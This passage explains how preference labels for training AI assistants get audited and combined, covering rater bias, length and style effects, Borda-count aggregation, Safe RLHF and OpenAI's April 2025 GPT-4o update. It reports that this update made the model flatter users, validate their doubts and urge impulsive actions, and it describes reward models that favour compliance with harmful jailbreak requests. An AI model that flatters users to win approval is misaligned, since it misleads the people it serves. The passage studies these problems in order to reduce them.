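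These raters had no stated criteria, so their scores are not evidence that anyone disobeyed instructions. The scores do show that accuracy may have little effect on ratings when people are asked about quality in general. The raters may not have cared much about accuracy or may not have noticed the errors.

Hosking and colleagues tested how easily raters miss errors by telling models to write either with authority or with caution and hiding these instructions from the raters. The researchers also checked a sample of about 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers acknowledge that they knew the hypothesis and that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The result still matters for auditing labels, because a rater who sincerely applies a criterion of truthfulness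 can choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one. Her label then reflects a factual mistake rather than her taste or the criterion.

Asking about each error separately did not remove the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers a model had written to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than the other answers, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression affects every other mark. In the headache example, someone who dislikes Answer B's bluntness might also underrate its accuracy.

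The other influential study concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) labelled features of the responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data and used them to predict the raters' choices. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. Anthropic's raters wrote the messages themselves, so a response that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater.

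Raters who prefer a response that agrees with the user may be rewarding accuracy rather than flattery. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, for example, an accurate response will agree with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore used a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. It covered Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers that a model had written to express diverse values. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree in preference data depends on the claim, the subject and how researchers collected the labels, which is a narrower claim than that human raters generally reward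 flattery.

### Finding features without choosing them first

The 2023 studies could detect only the features that researchers had thought to measure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead has a language model read pairs of outputs with their labels and propose principles that would explain the choices. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests the kept principles on the data and discards those that do badly. It then measures how often a language model that follows the remaining principles makes the same choices as the raters.

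A high score on this test means that the principles summarize the choices well, but the raters may not have had them in mind. "Choose the more thorough answer" and "choose the longer answer" might reproduce the labels equally well. An auditor who expects raters to have applied the company's criteria could easily pick the first and overlook the second.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, rely less on language models to propose explanations. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its content, subtract one list from the other, and train a small neural network to describe the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model names each feature after reading pairs that strongly show it, and another model tests whether the name fits other pairs. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance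 of winning, controlling for the difference in length.

Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Its features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did, so they miss much of what predicts raters' choices. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness may decide those choices and the method probably can't detect it. Their results therefore apply to subjective conversations, where taste can matter most.

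They applied the method to seven datasets. Some of the effects are as follows.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
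| PRISM | Won't express a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Anthropic's expanded instructions asked for humility on important questions and allowed the assistant to find out what it needed to know before helping, but the labels in the first two rows favour direct answers. Raters may have ignored the instructions. However, a clarifying question is unhelpful when the request is already clear, and many expressions of uncertainty are evasive. To determine whether raters ignored the instructions, an auditor would have to read the pairs and separate justified uncertainty from the rest.

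In the last row, Community Alignment's raters seem to have been penalizing answers that strayed from the question, in line with most written criteria. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The feature alone could mislead an auditor into inferring that the raters don't care about the environment, though 75% of them describe themselves as politically in the centre or on the left.

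The researchers also distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A dataset can reveal a preference only about qualities in which the two answers differ. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers all came from one model, so they had a similar style but recommended different things. If both answers to every medical question advise seeing a doctor, the labels cannot show whether raters apply a criterion about referrals. An auditor should therefore check that the answers differ on a criterion before concluding that raters ignored it.

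### What a preference for length means

Raters tend to choose longer answers, and critics often treat this as evidence of superficial taste. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated for PRISM. Among answers to the same prompt, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any of the eleven other features the study measured. An answer one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote it.

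A longer answer can also be better by the criteria. It may include a warning the shorter one omits, or cover a second possible cause. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the longer answer contains something useful that the shorter one lacks, and raters choose it in 48 of them. In the other 40 pairs the two answers are equally useful, and raters choose the longer one in 20. Overall they choose the longer answer 68% of the time, even though they have no taste for length. If they instead chose it in 30 of those 40 pairs, something besides usefulness would be influencing them.

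Chen and colleagues found evidence for more than one explanation. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, as we might expect if those questions need fuller answers. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. They may have been right, or they may have taken length as a sign of substance without checking, which would resemble the mistake that Hosking and colleagues found with assertive answers.

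Personal taste also seems to have had some influence. People who asked for shorter answers more often in their feedback on other conversations gave length less weight. The weight was about 0.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often they asked, which is small compared with the overall effect of 5.6. But the method for detecting these requests missed most of the indirect ones, so the true relationship may be stronger.

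Raters may apply a criterion even when a count of words or phrases doesn't reveal it. In the study, phrases expressing caution had almost no association with ratings, but they also had almost no association with how safe people thought an answer was. They were a poor measure of safety, so this result doesn't show that people didn't care about it. Similarly, people who said before the conversations that they valued an attribute did not give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute.

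An auditor who suspects that raters like long answers could test this with a few new ratings. She would take a good short answer, add sentences that only repeat its content, and ask raters to compare the two versions under the original instructions. If they prefer the padded version, the reason can't be that it contains more information. They may like long answers, or they may assume that a longer answer contains more. Asking them which version gives more information would help separate these explanations.

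### Votes on LMArena

Comparing labels with choices from people who had no role criteria to apply also helps. The best-known source of such choices is LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a message, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The visitor is the user and can vote for any reason.

Movva and colleagues found that in these votes, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. They read the pairs behind the refusal result and confirmed that many refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answers often contained unsafe content. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning.

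Anthropic's criteria may not explain this difference. Someone who asks LMArena for a sexual story presumably wants one, whereas Anthropic's raters in the harmlessness task wrote bad requests because it was their job. The two groups also saw different answers. PRISM's participants also talked to the models themselves, yet they disliked the informal tone that LMArena's voters rewarded. Differences between people and settings can therefore be as large as the one we might attribute to the instructions.

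Because developers use LMArena to rank models, its operators also publish rankings adjusted for style. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + s)))

Here s is the estimated advantage that answer A gets from differences in length and formatting. Suppose one model's answers beat another's 65% of the time, a gap of 0.62 in the unadjusted scores. If the first model uses more headings and lists, and the estimated advantage from this across all the votes is 0.41, the adjusted gap is 0.21. The first model would then be expected to win only about 55% of the time if both models used the same style.

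The adjusted ranking is useful, but it doesn't separate taste from quality. If someone asks how to reset a router, numbered steps make the answer easier to follow, so they should count in its favor under a sensible criterion of helpfulness. The adjustment removes that advantage along with any that comes only from voters liking bold text. Other tastes, such as a liking for jokes or flattery or a dislike of refusals, still affect the adjusted scores.

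Movva and colleagues estimated how much the refusals mattered by reversing the votes in pairs where their method had detected the problem. This moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original votes are better evidence of what the site's visitors wanted, but the altered votes come closer to a standard under which an assistant should refuse dangerous requests.

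### People's own rankings and OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares personal preferences with a written standard more directly. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, chose prompts for which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, and had each participant rank four answers by their own preference. The participants did not review the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

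People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on principles about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure has some of the same weaknesses as Buyl's results. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, so a different model might produce a different ranking. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so it may have filled gaps in the Model Spec with what people usually like, which would inflate the agreement. A sample of rankings by the people who wrote the Model Spec would help measure this, but OpenAI says they could not have judged the hundreds of thousands of rankings the project required.

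OpenAI treated the disagreements mainly as evidence about community views. Researchers and reasoning models looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' rankings. Staff then decided which to adopt, setting some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI also points out that participants judged answers in isolation, so someone might rank an erotic answer highly without considering what would happen if children could get the same answer.

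The result also gives a rough idea of how often people match a standard that nobody has asked them to apply, which most audits lack. If personal preferences agree with the Model Spec 80% of the time, a company whose trained raters match its criteria 80% of the time can't conclude that they followed its instructions. The two figures would come from different prompts and answers, so the company needs its own baseline. It could show the pairs of answers from its dataset to a separate group, ask which answers they would rather receive, and note where most of that group chose against the criteria.

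Suppose the second group's preferences match the criteria in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The trained raters follow the criteria in 720 of those 800 pairs and in 80 of the other 200. They therefore follow the criteria in 80% of all pairs, but in only 40% of the pairs where the criteria and the common taste favour different answers.

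## Combining the labels and training on them

An audit may show that some raters followed the criteria while others followed their taste. A company that has already paid for the labels may still train on all of them and hope that the differences average out. The reward model then gives each answer one score, although the raters used two standards.

### Two standards in one score

Suppose many raters compare the headache answers. 60% of the raters apply the company's criterion and choose the safer Answer B 90% of the time. The other 40% follow a taste for comfort, as Ana does, and choose B only 20% of the time. Overall, raters choose B in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each rate of choosing B into a score gap between the answers.

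| Labels | How often raters choose B | Score gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who apply the criterion | 90% | 2.20 |
| Raters who follow their taste | 20% | −1.39 |
| All raters | 62% | 0.49 |

The two groups lean strongly in opposite directions, so the pooled gap of 0.49, which indicates a slight lean towards B, describes neither. The average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by group size, would be 0.76. The pooled gap differs from this average because pooling combines the choices before converting them into a score.

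The gap shrinks as fewer raters apply the criterion. It reaches zero when the share p of raters who apply it satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 3/7, or about 43%. Below that share, Answer A gets the higher score despite its false promise, even if 40% of raters follow the instructions.

p is the share of the labels, not of the raters. If the people who follow their taste work twice as fast as the others, they supply 80 labels for every 60 from the criterion group, and the gap is exactly zero. A company that pays by the task, as Anthropic did, could easily get this imbalance.

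Training the assistant can then turn a small gap into a near-certain choice. The usual objective is the score minus a penalty, with weight w, for differing from the earlier model. If the earlier model gave only A and B, equally often, the best solution makes the odds of B equal to exp(gap / w). When w is 0.1, a gap of 0.49 gives odds of about 130 to one, so the assistant gives B 99% of the time. It gives B 31% of the time if 40% of raters apply the criterion, and only 3% if 30% do. Real training doesn't reach this exact solution, but its result can still depend heavily on the mix of raters.

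### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the standard a rater applied, the rater's identity, the day of the week and passing errors of judgement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues open with the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. When the company trains on users' choices, the assistant mentions the grant less often. To use invented numbers, reading about the grant might lower satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raise it by ten for the other 20%. Average satisfaction would rise by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons would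 still go against the grant. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons, however many there are, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares.

They also tested hidden context on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both sets, without marking which question each rater had answered. They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to trick an assistant into producing harmful content.

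| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise, and it still scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, since harmful responses often look helpful. The researchers didn't train an assistant with these models, so the percentages describe the models' scores and not an assistant's behaviour.

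In this case the developer knows which question produced each label and could easily keep that information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may also label by different objectives, and no dataset records those differences.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when labels depend on hidden context and every pair of answers is compared equally often, a flexible reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count. The Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Equally frequent comparisons are a realistic assumption for a single prompt, since OpenAI turned each ranking from its raters into all the possible pairs.

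A third headache answer, D, shows why this matters. It is as warm as A but shorter, makes no promise, and suggests seeing a doctor if the headaches last another month. The 60% who apply the criterion rank the answers B, D, A, because D is less safe than B but better than A, which makes a false promise. The 40% who follow their taste rank them D, A, B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose nobody deviates from these rankings.

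| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| D | 100% | 40% | – | 70% |

B beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, but D has the highest average win rate. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put D about 0.31 above B, which predicts that raters will choose D over B 58% of the time, even though 60% of raters chose B.

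A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Borda's failure to always select one, even when one exists, among the problems that RLHF inherits. D also won only because A was included. If the company had never shown raters A, B would have won by 60 to 40. A company can therefore change which answer scores highest by adding a poor answer to the comparison, even if no rater changes their mind about the other two.

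Whether D should win depends on what the labels record. If all the raters were users reporting their tastes, D would be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. If the company asked all the raters to apply its criterion, D wins only because some of them didn't, since everyone who applied it ranked B first.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the criterion group ranked D last instead of second, D's average would fall to 40% and B would win. Contract raters rarely know enough about the training to try this, but an organised group of users might.

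In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single set of scores as those of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They ask how much real users lose when a company satisfies this mythical user instead. In their model, each user's choices follow her own Bradley–Terry formula. Her satisfaction with an answer ranges from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably she chooses the answer she likes better. When β is 5, she picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time.

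If each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the best possible average satisfaction is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves, or 2.5 times when β is 5. For standard RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least roughly twice as large, and it can become far larger when training has to keep the assistant close to the earlier model. Nash learning from human feedback has a worst-case ratio of about β/2, the lowest possible. It trains the assistant toward a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, which with our three answers means always giving B.

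These are worst cases, so losses on ordinary data may be much smaller. The measure also assumes that the goal is to satisfy users. A company that wants raters to apply its criterion needs to know which of them did, and it can't learn that by changing the voting rule.

### Choosing how to combine labels

Developers have several alternatives to treating every label alike, and each one suits a different reading of the labels.

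| Method | Labels it suits |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Judgements of fact or company policy by raters who are usually right |
| Keeping the whole distribution | Reports of what a population likes or believes |
| Giving some raters more weight | Judgements by raters who differ in skill, or in how much the outcome affects them |
| A separate reward model for each user or group | Stable tastes that differ between people |
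| A separate reward model for each criterion | Judgements against several criteria that can conflict |

Majority vote makes the mixed pool look more united than it is. If the company assigns five random raters to each pair like the headache pair, B wins the vote 72% of the time instead of 62%, and the score gap grows from 0.49 to 0.93, though no rater has become more careful. If fewer than 43% of raters applied the criterion, larger panels would choose Answer A increasingly often. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in MultiPref. On pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority votes gave the favoured answer a 79% chance on average, against 67% for a model trained on every label.

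Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wider range indicates more hidden context. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. An auditor could look for a low figure like this to check whether a dataset mixes standards, though differences in taste would lower it too.

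The researchers then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of each range, so a response scored well only if it looked acceptable under nearly every standard. With this method, their best model scored the harmful response higher for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1% with its average scores, and it predicted helpfulness choices equally well. Such caution is reasonable for jailbreaks, but for the headache question the method would probably rank D first, because some raters strongly dislike A and others strongly dislike B. If a company's criterion requires B, the company would get an answer that looks safer but still tells the woman to wait a month.

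Weighting raters requires deciding what makes a rater better. A common method gives each rater her own β, which is high if her choices closely follow the shared scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that this one number describes the rater in every context, though she may apply the criteria to code and follow her taste on health. The method is also circular, because the majority largely determines the shared scores. Ana would look unreliable if most raters applied the criterion, but if most shared her taste, the method would treat the people applying the criterion as unreliable and reduce their influence.

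Gold labels avoid this circularity. If they let the company identify the criterion group and count that group's labels twice, the weighted share for B would rise from 62% to 72.5%, a gap of 0.97. This is still less than half the gap of 2.20 that the criterion group's labels would produce alone. If the company wants only its criterion applied, it should drop the other labels from this task.

Some raters may deserve more weight because of their position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a majority vote would teach the assistant that such content is harmless. They suggest selecting raters from the people most exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For copied stories, they suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. These rules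 treat labels as evidence of harm or as claims that people are entitled to make, so they would make little sense for judging which poem is funnier.

Personalisation suits that kind of question. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check that a person's preference is stable before personalising to it. Otherwise, they may fit an assistant to a few arbitrary clicks. Developers also need to know who made each choice and need several choices from each person. Gölz and colleagues note that sorting people into groups is impossible when users are unlabelled and each makes perhaps one comparison. Personalisation can also undermine a role criterion. A reward model fitted to Ana would reward telling her that her headaches are nothing to worry about, which the company's criterion was supposed to prevent.

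### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

*Safe RLHF* used the last method in the table. Researchers at Peking University had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violations. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Some initially found it hard to tell the two apart, so the team wrote separate guides with examples. The team also tested about 200 candidates against its own answer key and kept the 70 who reached 90% accuracy.

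The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Rankings alone can't show whether the better of two answers is acceptable, so the team also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe marks. This training treats each mark as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The model should give answers marked unsafe a cost above zero and those marked safe a cost below it.

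The assistant then learns to produce the most helpful answers it can while keeping the average cost below a limit. In simplified form, training maximises

R − λC

where R is the average helpfulness score, C is the average cost relative to the limit, and λ is the weight on safety. The algorithm raises λ while the assistant exceeds the limit and lowers it once the assistant is safe enough. The company therefore sets a limit on harm, and training finds the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness.

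The team applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On the team's test prompts, many of which invited harmful answers, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. People also judged the final model more helpful. GPT-4 judged that seven versions with a fixed λ, from 0.01 to 100, combined helpfulness and harmlessness less well. When the team instead trained on a single overall preference, helpfulness improved notably but harmlessness much less.

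However, the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. Three answers with costs of −4, −4 and 5 average −1 and satisfy a limit of zero. Separate labels also cover only the criteria that someone wrote down. The 14 categories include misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but not bad medical advice as such. If a crowdworker decided that Answer A's promise fell outside these categories, the cost model would learn that A was safe, and the reward model might score A higher for its five detailed paragraphs.

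*Safe RLHF-V* extended the approach to questions about images in 2025. In May of that year, OpenAI explained that a new reward signal based on users' feedback had probably helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic. It also said that it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Keeping users' approval separate lets a company choose how much weight to give it.

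### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

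The ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if every signal stays accurate. A user plans to leave her job and open a café, and has forgotten to include rent in her budget. The primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the approval signal scores it two points below. The frank answer wins by 0.4 points if the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the approval signal 20%, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if the weights are 60% and 40%.

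Users aren't asked a specific question when they give a thumbs-up, so they may press the button because an answer was correct, because it was kind, or because it praised their plan. The label accurately records their approval in all three cases. But the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so when users approve of sycophantic answers, their ratings conflict with OpenAI's criteria for the assistant's role.

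OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem partly because they also measured approval. In a trial with a small number of users, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people used the model. The users seemed to like it, as we would expect of a model that had learned to please them. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

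Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI describes this kind of testing as partly a matter of judgement and taste, but the testers had internalised the Model Spec, and their impressions reflected the criteria better than users' ratings did. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

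OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of users. The company published no experiment that removed only the ratings. The account does show that users' approval and the company's criteria can conflict in a real product.

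In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and more control to users. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction might help if people come to regret flattering advice, but satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and people may get used to being flattered. In its later account, OpenAI puts the criteria for the assistant's role ahead of approval by committing to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when users' ratings look good.

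### AI graders with written criteria

One way to keep raters' taste out of the labels is to have a language model apply the criteria. The model receives the user's message, one or more answers and the criteria. It may score each answer, or it may choose or rank answers, as in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* project. It may also mark narrow statements as true or false, as HealthBench's grader does. A program can add up the marks and use the total as a reward during training.

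A company that uses an AI grader at least knows what the grader was asked, because it has the prompt. The company can also change one sentence of the criteria and regrade everything overnight. But when the criteria leave something open, the grader's labels depend on tendencies from its training, much as a human rater's labels depend on her taste.

Zhang and colleagues found several such tendencies when they gave a grader a general prompt for comparing answers. In pairs where both answers refused a request and people disagreed about which refusal was better, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%. Those that plainly said the assistant couldn't comply won 22% and lost 71%. When requests were unclear, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94.

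The same tendencies affect published tests. The researchers examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI grader. In 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and the grader always preferred the answers that complied. An assistant that followed its company's policy of refusing doubtful requests would therefore get a low score. The grader's general prompt contained no such policy, so a fairer test would give the grader the company's criteria.

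Written criteria don't guarantee that the grader applies them correctly, so developers usually compare its marks with people's. *Safe RLHF* reported that its final model's helpfulness had risen by 245 Elo points according to GPT-4's judgements and 364 according to people's, and described the two results as almost consistent. Both show an improvement, but they differ on its size, and the comparison alone can't show whose judgements were closer to the guidelines.

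Such a check can mislead when the pool is mixed. Suppose a grader applies the company's criterion perfectly and chooses the safer answer in every pair like the headache pair. If 60% of the raters apply the criterion, the grader matches 62% of the pool's labels. A developer might conclude that it makes mistakes in 38% of cases, although it makes none. If only 30% of the raters apply the criterion, the perfect grader matches 41% of the labels, while a grader that always picks the comforting answer matches 59%. The developer would then choose the worse grader, or rewrite the better one's prompt until it started preferring the comforting answer.

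Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting general tests of this kind to pairs on which people agree, which avoids penalising an assistant for a defensible policy. But when the test is meant to check a grader, this limit would remove many of the pairs on which criteria and taste conflict, and a grader that matched the raters' tastes could pass easily. A company needs reference labels for those pairs from people who have shown that they can apply the criteria. If the grader is supposed to predict what users like, the company needs users' own choices instead. In both cases, someone has to find out which question the raters were answering before using their labels to judge the grader.
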